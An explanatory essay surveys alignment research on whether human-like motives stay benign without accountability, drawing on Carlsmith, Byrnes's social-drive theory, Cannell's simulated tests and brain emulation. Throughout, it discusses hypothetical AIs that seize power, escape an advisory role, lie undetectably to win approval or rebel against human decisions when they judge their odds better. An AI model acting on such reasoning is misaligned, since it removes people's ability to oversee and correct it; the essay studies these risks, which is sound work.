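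In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith mainly argues that an AI's motives about how to act can be somewhat wrong and still be safe. He is answering Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect AIs with strange motives to take over the world and make it worthless. Carlsmith accepts that present methods can't produce an AI with long-term aims good enough for it to optimise the future with nobody able to correct it, and he doesn't think developers should try. An AI with perfect long-term aims might well take over too, since it could do more good in charge than by leaving fallible humans in control. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and turn down any chance to seize power.

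He illustrates the difference with pictures of cats. A program with a rough concept of a cat can usually recognise one in an unfamiliar photograph, even if its concept differs a little from ours. If it had to produce the most catlike image possible, every flaw in the concept would matter, because the program would be searching for images that exploit those flaws. Recognising that a plan amounts to seizing power is more like recognising a cat. The agent only has to rule the plan out, not find the action that refuses power most strongly of all possible actions.

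Carlsmith also imagines an AI system that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in every test but differs from it in some odd cases. Human ideas of honesty vary similarly. Bob and Sally may agree about all everyday cases and disagree about a few bizarre ones. Someone who trusts Sally to be honest in an unusual situation has some reason to be less sure about Bob, but no reason to expect Bob to lie. Even where they disagree, neither is likely to conclude that honesty requires taking over the world. A slightly wrong aim for the whole future is more dangerous, because nearly any such aim gives an agent a reason to want power.

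This seems right about many decent people. Their honesty doesn't depend on having worked out that theft makes the future worse, so a small change in their view of the ideal future would not turn them into thieves. This may be the best argument for trusting someone like Maria, whatever may be wrong with her larger opinions.

Carlsmith describes several ways such motives can fail. An agent that still badly wants some outcome may find a way to get it without breaking any of its rules, a problem AI researchers call the *nearest unblocked neighbour*. For example, a ruler who never lies could still mislead a country by choosing which true things its newspapers report. Making the rules absolute causes other problems, since an agent might become obsessed with the tiniest risk of breaking one, or find that every option breaks at least one. Carlsmith therefore prefers rules that carry great but limited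 weight.

The weight someone gives a moral rule may be enough in ordinary life but too small at the scale of a planet. Suppose that Maria has promised to resign after a year, and that she considers breaking a promise as bad as a thousand deaths. As a caretaker, she would almost never have a reason to break one. As ruler, she might believe that another year under her would save one person in every 100,000. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 80,000 lives, or 80 times the weight of her promise. She might also be wrong about those lives and have nobody in a position to tell her.

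A refusal to seize power also protects other people only while the agent lacks it, and Maria already has it. The closest she could come is to hand it back. Until then, she could refuse to kill, imprison or deceive anyone, which would go a long way towards meeting the less demanding standards of benevolence. But she could not govern by refusals alone. Leaving every hospital budget and border as she found it would also be a decision, and she would need some view of how the world should turn out to judge whether it was a good one. Her scruples might not last, either, if they rest partly on pride in being admired, as Byrnes thinks such motives do in most people.

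### Not having to find out

Carlsmith thinks that a great many people, given control of the future, would do far better than a paperclipper, both by not killing everyone and by making the world a good place to live. He is more doubtful about asking how much someone would like a universe that another person had optimised without limit, because this is an extreme test that people have never had to pass to live together.

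People have never shared a single set of values. Shared norms help keep the peace, but so do courts, elections, rival powers and other people's ability to retaliate. Carlsmith thinks these arrangements exist partly so that nobody has to find out what their neighbours would do as dictator. If he is right, people may be kind in everyday life partly because they hardly ever hold the kind of power that would test whether they would stay benevolent with it.

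One reader of his essay argued that people can do well while sharing the world with powerful beings whose values differ from theirs. Population growth adds billions of such beings and shrinks each person's share of power, yet few people would expect to be better off on an Earth with 800 million inhabitants instead of 8 billion. The reader allowed that this might not hold if the newcomers were warlike or united against everyone else.

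Dividing power is not enough to protect people. Carlsmith imagines a world shared among machines that want staples and machines that want drawing pins, none of which care about people. The machines might bargain peacefully with each other and leave humans with nothing, because humans have nothing to offer them. Agents with good values need to hold some of the power, though not all of it.

In 2025 Carlsmith wrote that he had not seen a strong explanation of why a balance of power would make slightly wrong values less dangerous, though he thought there might be one. The example of the ruler with a trillion strange options suggests a possible explanation. The option she likes best looks wonderful by her own standard, but other people's standards have different flaws, so few of them are likely to agree. If they could refuse, they would block most options of that kind and push her back towards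 the familiar policies, where her judgement is fairly good. With vast power, she would have to recognise those options as mistakes by herself, using the same standard that made them look attractive.

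## Brain-like AGI and whether human social drives survive without accountability

The programmers of a brain-like AGI would have more control over its motives than anyone has over Maria's. They could leave out spite, strengthen compassion and pick the people whose good opinion the machine cares about. If human kindness comes from drives that scientists can identify, a machine with suitable versions of them might be kinder than most people. But such a machine could gain vast power soon after it started work, so its builders would need to know whether those drives still produce kindness in an agent that nobody can hold accountable.

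### The argument from existence

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Steven Byrnes imagines that a team has worked out how to reproduce human intelligence in a machine. The machine is already powerful, and it lies and cheats to get whatever its reward function favours. Other teams will probably catch up within a year or two. The first team asks Byrnes what reward function it should write instead. He thinks this scenario would probably end in human extinction, but he looks for the plans with the best chance of avoiding it.

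He starts with people because some of them do good. If humans can do things that eventually lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too. If humans can't, humanity is doomed whatever anyone builds.

A third possibility is that humans could reach a good future together even though nobody could safely trust any one of them to deliver it alone. The campaigners who got Britain to abolish its slave trade did so by persuading Parliament, without first being given supreme power. Human-like machines that shared power with each other and with people might manage this too. But Byrnes mostly has in mind a single superintelligent machine with no rival, and no human has ever been in that position. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), which considers the case where a few people control an AGI able to dominate humanity, suggests that no human is trustworthy enough for so much power.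 If so, a machine with perfectly human motives could be dangerous because of them.

The argument also shows only what is possible. Some humans torture prisoners, so sufficiently human-like machines could too. Byrnes accepts this and doesn't want to copy human instincts wholesale. Those instincts include bloodlust and a hunger for status, and they have always operated in human bodies and cultures, at human speed.

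### Equal power

In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that people are a neglected source of evidence about how minds come to care about things. A critic replied that many researchers had already considered how humans come to care about each other and had concluded that the mechanisms wouldn't carry over to AI. The critic argued that people have fairly similar amounts of power, and that they treat animals, which have much less, far worse than they treat each other. The critic wouldn't expect someone to care much about others if they had held all the power in the world since birth and had learned to settle every conflict by destroying the other side.

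The critic suggested one way that equality might matter. A strong, healthy woman could support rules that favour the strong, but if she fell ill, those rules would hurt her just when she most needed help. She therefore has a selfish reason to support the principle that everyone counts equally, and people may then apply that principle to those who have never been strong. A machine that could never become weak would lack that selfish reason, though it might still learn the principle from people.

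One of the post's defenders answered that nobody could be confident either way without a detailed account of how human values form. No bird can lift a ton, but aircraft that rely on the same aerodynamics can. Similarly, if researchers understood why some people care about weaker beings, they might be able to produce the same concern in a much more powerful agent. Others mentioned loving parents, pet owners and vegans, who all care about beings far less powerful than themselves.

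The critic doubted that any explanation in psychology had ever met the defender's standard. If none has, optimists can't be confident either, and how people treat animals is still evidence, though not proof. Engineers could also learn from aircraft that crashed, but a team that gave vast power to a machine with slightly wrong motives might not get a second attempt.

The defender also drew hope from how much people differ. Finding the kindest of 1,000 people takes only about ten halvings of the group, which is very little selection compared with what machine training can apply. But the selection has to be for the right trait. Suppose that kindness among equals has a correlation of 0.3 with kindness under vast power. Of 1,000 people, the one who is kindest among equals would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in that trait, but on average only about 1 above average in kindness under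 vast power. Selecting harder for kindness among equals would mostly increase kindness among equals.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) formally models a related worry. Different lines of AI systems compete, and the aligned ones, which behave in ways that benefit people, bear a cost, c. In return, people help them recover from shocks, which occur with probability p. If people offer no other reward, selection supports an aligned share of at most p/c. With a cost of 0.1 and a 1% chance of a shock, that is 10%. The share falls to zero once the AI systems' own ability to recover reaches about a tenth of people's ability to restore them. Rewards that reliably offset the cost can raise the share to 100%, but someone has to be able to provide them.

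The model is about which kinds of AI spread, so it matters most if many systems compete. A single machine that cared about people wouldn't stop caring just because a more selfish design could have outcompeted it. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) raises a similar worry about one machine. If it serves people's goals while they ignore its own, it lacks a robust reason to keep cooperating once it is stronger than they are. That is true if it cooperates only for what it gets back, but a machine that cares about people already has a reason to cooperate. The question is then whether it would keep caring.

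### Cannell's simulated worlds

An earlier plan to copy human altruism included a way to find out. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposed machines that begin, like children, by selfishly gaining skills and control over their surroundings. As they grow up, they learn what other agents want, and their designers connect this knowledge to the machines' own goals so that they are altruistic by adulthood. Cannell thought evolution had done something similar. In his account, a crude innate circuit responds to signs of another person's feelings, and a better, learned concept becomes active at the same moments. This match identifies which concept the circuit should connect to.

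Cannell wanted to test these machines in simulated societies. In the final test, the most successful agent gains enormous power and must either keep it forever while everyone else stays dead, or give up its own life to revive and empower the others. The test would show how an agent behaves with vast power without giving it any in the real world. The King Lear problem had seemed to make that impossible.

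The test works only if the agents don't suspect they are being tested. Cannell would therefore raise them in low-technology worlds where nobody has thought of a computer. He would also leave out religions in which a god judges the dead, since a believer might behave well in the hope of a reward. But to do useful work, an agent that passed would have to learn about computers, simulations and the rest of human knowledge, and it might then no longer think as it did during the test.

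In his reply, *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes agreed that researchers should learn how human social instincts work well enough to program them. But he expected perhaps 30 such instincts, while Cannell seemed to expect about five, and he thought existing research mostly failed to answer the questions that mattered. He also disliked Cannell's idea of building machines to make humans as empowered as possible, because that goal might conflict with people spending their power on things they enjoy. A machine pursuing it might even replace friendship and trust with a system of contracts that coordinated people better. Cannell answered that the machine would also model people's short-term wants directly, and that its designers could limit how much it changed people.

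### Four social drives

Byrnes has since developed his own theory of where kindness comes from. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he proposes that a single brain circuit produces four kinds of reward. Which one a person gets depends on whether she sees someone as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about her.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about her |
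|---|---|---|
| She sees a friend | *Sympathy Reward*: the friend's pleasure feels good and the friend's distress feels bad | *Approval Reward*: it feels good when the friend thinks well of her, and bad when the friend doesn't |
| She sees an enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward*: the enemy's suffering feels good | *Provocation Reward*: it feels good to pick a fight |

When Maria drives her neighbour to hospital, Sympathy Reward makes his relief pleasant to her, and Approval Reward makes his gratitude pleasant. Both rewards are stronger for people who seem important to her.

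People can trigger Approval Reward just by thinking. According to *Social drives 2* (2025), someone who imagines a friend admiring what she is doing gets a faint version of the pleasure she would feel if the friend were there. Byrnes guesses that a typical person does this perhaps 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He thinks this is what pride is, and that it explains why people follow norms when they are alone. It also helps people make long-term plans. A man saving up for a car enjoys saving because he can picture telling his friends how well he is doing.

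Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) that ordinary machine training doesn't produce pride. If a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices a robot following the rules, the robot learns to want her to notice it doing so. It has no reason to follow them when she isn't looking. The human reward system, by contrast, responds to a person's own thoughts, including those nobody else can see. Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write Approval Reward into a machine. Language models do behave somewhat as if they had it, because they learn by imitating people. Researchers disagree about whether this behavior would last in more capable models, and Byrnes takes no side, since he doesn't expect language models to lead to AGI.

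He would leave the two hostile rewards out of a machine, perhaps by having it see everybody as a friend. The machine could still stop a bully out of sympathy for the victim. But people may understand an emotion partly by briefly feeling it themselves, so a machine incapable of spite might misread people who feel it. A commenter suspected that whatever produces friendship tends to produce enmity too, and that a machine would resist having only one of them more strongly as it became more capable.

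Parts of this theory have better support than others. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) separates the parts of the brain that hold innate drives from those, such as the cortex, that learn during a person's life. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes says rodent studies have clearly established that small groups of neurons, especially in the hypothalamus, can control innate social reactions. Good models also exist for how such groups work. For example, one set of neurons is active when an animal is hungry and another when it is full, and each suppresses the other.

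Byrnes supposes that "friend" and "enemy" work the same way. But he acknowledges under *Social drives 2* that the neurons in question are, as far as he knows, "not yet known to science". The claim that one circuit explains compassion, spite, status-seeking and obedience to norms is also conjecture. He calls it elegant, but says there could just as well have been two, three or seven circuits. His account of pride relies mainly on introspection and everyday examples.

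A reader pointed out that wanting approval can explain why people keep punishing those who break harmless norms, such as rules about clothes, but not why anyone started. Byrnes suggested that people first get angry with those who spoil things for them, and that everyone then learns to read anger as a sign of what somebody values. He had not worked out the first step in detail. The theory is also changing quickly. In June 2026 he added a note to an older post, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, advising people not to bother reading it because so little of it still seemed right.

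### Forced bliss

A ruler motivated only by sympathy would be dangerous. Byrnes describes Sympathy Reward as mostly creating a desire for people to feel pleasure and not pain, regardless of what else they might want. A superintelligent machine with only that desire might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or kill everyone and fill the universe with *hedonium*, matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

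People feel a weaker version of the same temptation. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes says that sympathy gives us some motive to slip a perfect antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, and that sympathy was part of the motive for lobotomies. Most of us wouldn't drug a friend, and he credits Approval Reward for that. We want to be, and to be seen as, people who respect others' wishes.

A machine would need both drives, and Byrnes argues both sides of whether they could coexist. The pessimistic argument is that the desire for bliss would eventually win. A machine that wanted bliss but also wanted to follow society's norms might slowly change those norms, perhaps without meaning to, until people approved of hedonium. The optimistic argument is that a machine proud of its effect on the world would see this coming and object. On this argument, human culture drifts because nobody is in charge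 of it, which would not be true under a single superintelligence.

The optimist then offers a more general argument. If Sympathy Reward were overwhelmingly strong, the machine would force bliss on everyone, and if it were vanishingly weak, the machine would do nothing, so at some strength in between it should do some good without overriding everything else. The pessimist half accepts this, but it doesn't quite follow. The machine's behavior could jump from one extreme to the other as the strength increases, with no setting that produces anything in between. The right setting might also depend on how much power the machine has, in which case builders who found it in a weak machine would have to find it again in a strong one.

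### Who gets sympathy

Byrnes thinks people are born with crude detectors for other people, which respond to things like faces, voices, soft touch and ways of walking. These reliably lead a person to feel sympathy for family and not for bacteria. Between those extremes, who belongs in the moral circle varies from person to person, and it can change when someone reads, for example, a persuasive blog post about bees.

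A machine could care about too few things or too many. It might care about humans no more than humans care about bacteria, or it might spend resources that real people needed on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes regards Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the company's language model LaMDA, as a human example of the second mistake. He also speculates that before some point between about 1300 and 800 BC, adults in the Near East felt that realistic statues were alive, which would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols. If he is right, culture can greatly change which things people care about without any change in their genes.

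*Social drives 1* lists five ways that sympathy for a real person can fail. Someone may not think about the sufferer at all, may see him as an object, an enemy or a person of no importance, or may wrongly believe that he is fine. People have a motive to make these mistakes, because another person's distress is unpleasant and looking away brings relief. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps looking. He thinks they do so partly because they enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate.

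Byrnes is inclined to tune a machine to care specifically about people, and to treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. That would avoid some strange mistakes, but it would also preserve whatever indifference lets people keep billions of chickens in factory farms. A commenter raised the possibility that moral concern could fade with distance, with no clear cutoff. Someone ten times as far away would count for a hundredth as much if concern fell with the square of the distance, and a ten-thousandth as much if it fell with the fourth power. A machine whose concern fell that steeply might treat everyone near it impeccably while sacrificing foreigners for its own country's security.

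### The chance of being caught

In ordinary life, there is nearly always some chance, however small, that others will find out what someone has done. Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether norm-following and helpfulness depend on that chance. He presents the problem as another conversation between his pessimistic and optimistic sides.

The pessimist begins with the theory, close to Dai's, that people mostly want prestige and deceive themselves about it. Byrnes thinks the motive is real, but that the theory explains less than its supporters believe. A superintelligent machine that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it instead of earning their admiration, and then alter their brains so that they could adore it more.

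The pessimist's other example is Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes considers himself more scrupulous than average. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines the shame of being caught, and this comes to mind because it could happen. A machine with much more power and intelligence could think of lies that nobody would ever detect. The idea of being caught would then make no sense to it, so nothing would hold it back. The pessimist concludes that a desire for approval can get people of similar power to cooperate, because they can catch and shame each other, but it can't make a superintelligence be nice to humans.

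The optimist agrees that people want such things, but says that they also take pride in their virtues. Some people care how they would look to Jesus, or to a cartoon character. Nobody who wants to be worthy of a cartoon hero tries to gain power over him or brainwash him, because he doesn't exist. (The pessimist points out that some people write stories in which the hero compliments them.)

The pessimist then argues that pride can't last forever without support from real life, because people start to behave badly when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. The optimist doubts that this is always true of power, and offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample. The optimist adds that even if humans do need an occasional real risk of being caught, researchers could find out why, and might be able to build a machine without that need. The pessimist thinks the need has to do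 with how any mind keeps its moral reactions up to date.

Finally, the optimist points to Byrnes's honesty. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with someone in public, even if he knows they will think less of him, as long as he is confident that he is right. If he mainly feared disapproval, he should feel the reverse. He fears being dishonest or wrong, especially in public but also in private, because being honest and correct is part of how he sees himself.

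This kind of pride differs from caution. A ruthless machine that was afraid of getting caught would wait until it had a very good plan. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive extreme differences in power, but that "it's not automatic" because the machine has to be set up in a particular way.

The example shows that fear of disapproval isn't Byrnes's only reason for being honest, which fits the experiments in which some people gave money to strangers when no one was watching. But he has spent his whole life among people who could check what he said, so the example can't show how long his pride would last if no one could. A commenter gave the pessimist a better argument, that someone who is sure of being right may put up with disapproval now because he expects others to come round and approve later. Byrnes has said elsewhere that people sometimes stand up for a principle even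 when they think everyone will scorn them for it. That is harder to explain as a search for approval, though such people may be thinking of admirers they once had.

*Social drives 2* suggests why good habits might survive at first. Someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may feel anxious even though she knows it can't get out. Maria might likewise feel bad about breaking a promise even if she knew nobody would ever find out. Byrnes claims this only for the short term. He also thinks Approval Reward helps surround powerful people with flatterers. Flatterers are pleasant company, and followers especially want approval from someone so important, so even a frank person may start to flatter. The drive that made Maria a good neighbour could therefore cut her off from honest criticism once she ruled.

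One commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post thought that caution might be enough by itself, and favoured a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley to train AI systems to prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. People could then secure these systems' cooperation with a small payment, whatever their other goals.

Byrnes answered with an example in which the machine and the humans both want to stop a rogue superintelligence. If the machine rebels and tries to do the job itself, it has a 50% chance of success. People may reject its honest advice, so rebelling is the better choice for the machine unless that advice has a better than 50% chance of working. It might also give bad advice that sounds good and collect the payment. People could improve the odds by letting the machine act without their approval, but then it could take whatever it wanted and wouldn't need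 their money. The commenter agreed that Byrnes had found a real flaw, but thought the chance of success could rise above 99% if people deferred completely to capable machines. Even so, payment is a form of accountability, and it influences a machine only while people can withhold it.

### Two routes to pride

If pride is what might survive, what a machine is proud of matters a great deal. Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob could become a proud wine expert. In the first, led by admiration, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities love wine. He enjoys their approval when he talks about it, then learns to enjoy imagining their approval, and ends up proud of his knowledge. In the second, led by desire, Bob starts out loving the taste. When he meets other enthusiasts, he comes to associate them with his excitement about wine and starts to admire them. He then feels proud of being someone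 they would admire.

The admiration-led route looks easier to build, since programmers could choose whose approval the machine seeks. But if they choose a man called Hugh, they can't control what the machine learns from him. Hugh may admire honesty, but the only thing all his approving reactions have in common is his approval. The machine is therefore likely to learn to please Hugh, by lying if necessary. Byrnes thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because other people react at once to how someone seems.

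He prefers the desire-led route. A machine that hated feeling confused and loved understanding things might come to admire clear and truthful people, and then take pride in being like them. He thinks his own scrupulousness about honesty developed this way. Compassion might develop the same way, since everyone learns that compassionate people are good to have around, and so people come to admire compassion and take pride in showing it. A machine that had never needed anybody's help might not learn this.

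Byrnes used to think that this route relied partly on a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes, which a clever machine would soon correct. He now leans towards some kind of cross-talk between thoughts that involves no false belief, but he is still unsure how it works. He is partly terrified of relying on anything so convoluted in a machine that will gain unprecedented power and be able to modify itself, and partly hopeful that it is one case of a simpler principle that nobody has found yet. He also admits that he may like the plan partly because the machine would resemble him.

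Honesty doesn't guarantee benevolence, since an honest ruler could tell people exactly how she was going to mistreat them. But under Byrnes's favourite plan, the machine wouldn't rule. It would be a disagreeable truth-seeker that worked out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and explained the options to people, who would then decide. Its character would matter much less than if it ruled, unless it became so persuasive that people always did what it wanted.

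The AGI might also refuse to remain an adviser. If it cared too much about the future, it would escape and take charge, and if it cared too little, it wouldn't concentrate on what mattered. Byrnes tentatively expects that a level of concern between the two would avoid both problems, because some humans seem to have it. If the AGI did escape, people would have to hope that it would be a benevolent dictator and later give up power.

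One reader asked how such a machine would choose which truths to pursue, and suspected that people choose through an unconscious calculation about status. Byrnes replied that the machine should have long-term goals, as he does, along with a love of understanding and principles it is proud of. He also said he wouldn't want to be benevolent dictator of the universe, because the responsibility sounds terrifying. Many decent people probably feel the same, but someone who dreads ruling might still accept the role if the alternative seemed to be extinction.

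Byrnes next hopes to learn why people turn out so differently. He believes that much of the variation comes from genes that make some drives stronger or weaker, and that personality studies could show which of these differences make someone sincerely truthful or respectful of others. Another reader warned that there is so little research connecting personality to genes and the brain that Byrnes might have to start almost from scratch, and might find nothing.

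### Whether to keep learning

The pessimist had in mind a deeper problem, which Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose a system labels conduct as good or bad, and the labels shape what a machine instinctively likes and dislikes. For a person, the labels might come from other people's smiles and frowns. The designers have to decide whether the machine should ever stop learning from the labels.

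If the training of a machine's social instincts never stops, the labels it relies on will eventually go wrong. The machine might learn that kindness is whatever makes people look happy, which works well enough until someone invents a way to make people look happy directly. If the training does stop, the instincts stay the same while the machine's understanding of the world changes. It might have learned to recoil from killing when every mind had one body and died with it. That instinct gives no clear guidance about pausing one of a person's five copies or merging two of them.

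Designers face a related dilemma over whether to permanently fix some of the AGI's values, such as the belief that torture is wrong. If they don't, nobody can predict what goals the AGI will have after enormous changes in technology, but fixed values would prevent it from growing morally, and a rule that made sense in 2026 may fail badly in circumstances the designers never imagined.

Byrnes finds every option unacceptable. For a time, he kept rejecting one plan because of one side of a dilemma, then rejecting its replacement because of the other side. He now thinks both dilemmas are facts of life, since they would apply to humanity's future even if AGI were impossible. If forced to choose, he would mostly let the machine keep learning and leave its values open, as people do now, and trust it to use foresight to protect what it cares about. He would also have it think about new technologies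 before anyone builds them, although thinking hard about philosophy could by itself transform its picture of the world.

A commenter suggested a machine that predicts where a series of changes to itself would lead, and refuses to begin them if they would end in torture. It would also need some motive to defer to people, and its designers would have to make sure it didn't protect accidental quirks as strongly as its opposition to torture.

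People keep learning from each other's reactions partly because those reactions are hard to control. If Maria hurts a neighbour, he can scowl at her, complain to his friends or stop answering the door. If she were a ruler, she might see only smiles because her subjects feared her, and gradually come to believe that they enjoyed whatever she did to them. A machine that could alter people's minds could get the same smiles without frightening anyone.

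## What an emulated person would keep and what would change

The fifth premise, that the machine would share the person's values, seems more likely to hold for an emulation than for a brain-like AGI. A detailed enough scan of Maria's brain would capture all her social drives, including any that Byrnes has missed.

A perfect emulation would wake up with Maria's memories, habits and affections, and would react to any situation as she would. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a 2026 essay, compares this to playing an old Nintendo game on a laptop. A program that faithfully reproduces the console's logic will always play the game as the console did, including the bugs. If ten years of unchecked power would have made Maria a tyrant, they would do the same to a perfect emulation of her.

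An emulation might differ from Maria from the start because of copying errors. Or it might start out as Maria and then change, because its life would be unlike any a human has led. Better scanners would reduce the copying errors but not prevent the later changes.

### Errors in the copy

A working model of a brain needs rules for how neurons signal to each other from one millisecond to the next, and for how their connections change over days and years as the person learns. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the signalling rules are fairly well established, but the learning rules are the critical uncertainty. Drugs, hormones, lack of sleep and even small genetic differences can affect how people learn and feel. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore resemble Maria on a drug she can never stop taking. Her friends would recognise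 her, but she might be colder or more irritable, and an afternoon of tests might not reveal the change.

Readers of the fly essay disagreed about how exact a copy has to be. One pointed out that artificial neural networks still work after engineers remove connections or round off numbers, and thought that brains should be at least as robust. Another replied that those errors are mostly independent, while a mistake about how neurons work could push the whole brain in one direction. This reader gave the example of LSD, which transforms how a person thinks even though a dose may put only a millionth of a gram into the brain. The first reader answered that LSD also has clear effects on small groups of neurons in a dish, so developers could catch a mistake that large by comparing their model with living tissue.

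A flawed emulation might lose either its abilities or its good values first. If its abilities went first, the result would be a confused person who couldn't do much harm. But brain disease shows that someone can lose much of her kindness and remain fairly competent. People with one form of frontotemporal dementia often lose sympathy for others early on, while their memory still works fairly well. The disease attacks particular regions of the brain, though, and copying errors might affect it more evenly.

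Developers might also check the wrong things. If Byrnes is right that innate drives centre on the hypothalamus and brainstem, a team that judged an emulation by its memories and conversation could copy the cortex accurately without noticing that it had failed to reproduce the person's kindness. Neuroscientists don't fully agree even about memory. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them. About 70% agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on which neurons connect and how strongly, but there was no clear consensus on which physical details matter.

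### Flies, worms and imitations of people

Researchers are still working on much smaller brains. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 simplified neurons attached to a virtual body. The model largely leaves out learning and hormones, although the start-up's head announced in March 2026 that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that in September other researchers published a wiring map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord with more than 166,000 neurons. But a wiring map doesn't show how the neurons behave, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded every signal from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole.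 *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* suggests that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, and that a large international project to emulate a human brain might be possible in about a decade or more.

Convincing imitations may appear long before then, so lifelike behaviour is poor evidence of a faithful copy. Eon's fly walks because its virtual body already contains a program for walking, and the brain model only gives commands such as "go forward". The fly essay argues that a few simple rules could replace the brain model without making the video look much different. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made a similar point by training a model based on a worm's wiring to control a virtual fly's body (The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*).

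Models of people raise the same problem. A Stanford initiative plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). In a review, Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues predict that models of individuals will combine detailed maps of small brain regions, statistics about typical wiring and scans of the person's whole brain (The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*). A model of Maria built this way would be partly Maria and partly an average of strangers. It might help doctors, but Maria's record as a neighbour would not be evidence of how the model would use power.

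### Twenty-seven years in a day

Suppose the copy is perfect and runs at 10,000 times human speed. One day outside would feel to Maria like about 27 years. A neighbour's three-second greeting would seem to last more than eight hours, and an election four years away would seem 40,000 years away. She could think about each decision for a week while everyone else waited a minute, which might make her a more careful ruler. But her values could also change a great deal overnight, before anyone outside noticed.

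Such speeds may be a long way off. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an emulation on current hardware would need about 20,000 advanced AI chips and could run at up to about five times human speed. At that speed, twenty-seven years of experience would take more than five years, which would give other people time to see how she was changing.

Ordinary lives give some idea of how much people change over decades and how badly they predict it. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked thousands of adults to describe themselves either as they had been ten years earlier or as they expected to be ten years later. They compared, for example, 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories of the same decade of life. People expected to change less than those ten years older said they had changed. This held for personality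 and for how much people cared about ten basic values, such as security and success.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their former selves. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly addressed this with data from another survey, which tested the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. The similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.52, where 1 means no change. It was almost the same, 0.51, for people who remembered their past selves, but 0.65 for people who predicted their future selves. The other survey used different people and a different questionnaire, and it didn't cover values. Some of the apparent change is also noise, because people answer short questionnaires slightly differently each time.

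The link between past and present character may become very weak over longer periods. In 2016, Mathew Harris and colleagues reported on Scots whose teachers had rated their characters at age 14. At 77, the Scots rated themselves and were also rated by a friend or relative. These ratings hardly correlated with the teachers' ratings, perhaps partly because different people did the rating.

Change needn't make Maria worse. People tend to become more agreeable and more conscientious as they age. But if she promised before the scan to stay the same, her sincerity would not make the promise reliable. The comparison with human lives would also soon stop applying, because at 10,000 times human speed she would live through a century in under four days.

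### Living apart

At that speed, Maria could have company only if other emulations ran as fast as she did. Everyone else would seem to stand still. She would know they were people. But Byrnes thinks sympathy begins with crude reactions to faces, voices and movement, and a face that takes hours to smile might not trigger them.

In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. They reported several times as many conflicts with mission control as with each other. A small group of fast emulations might likewise get on well together and come to resent the slow people outside. The comparison is limited, though, because the crew had volunteered for a mission with an end date and needed mission control.

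Solitary confinement is more extreme, and the evidence about it is mixed. In New York City's jails, people who had spent time in solitary made up about 7% of admissions but accounted for more than half of acts of self-harm. That may be partly because troubled prisoners are more likely to be put there. A year-long study in Colorado found little average decline in the mental health of men held alone. Albert Woodfox spent most of four decades in a solitary cell in Louisiana. He taught a fellow prisoner to read while he was there, and campaigned for others after his release in 2016. His case shows that kindness can survive long isolation, but not how often it does. Prisoners are also among the least powerful people, so they are a poor guide to how a ruler who could be comfortable and admired would behave.

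### No body and no old age

An emulation might have a simulated body or none. If Maria were never tired, hungry or in pain, she might be more patient. Power had its strongest effect on the Swiss student leaders with high testosterone, so a version of her with less testosterone might handle power better, although the study only measured the hormone. People paralysed from the neck down don't become callous, which suggests that kindness can survive without most of the body's sensations. But they still have hormones and a face, and they depend on others every day.

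An emulation also need not grow old. Maria would then have less of a selfish reason to support rules that protect frail people. If she ruled badly, her subjects could not rely on old age to end her rule, as people often have with human tyrants.

### A million Marias

A person who runs on a computer can make copies of herself. If each copy could vote, Maria could win any election by making enough of them, without hurting anybody. In selectorate theory's terms, her winning coalition could consist entirely of herself and her copies. The copies would also begin with the same blind spots, so a million votes might represent one opinion. For now, emulations would need too much hardware for this. At an estimated 20,000 chips per emulation, all the world's advanced AI chips at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations.

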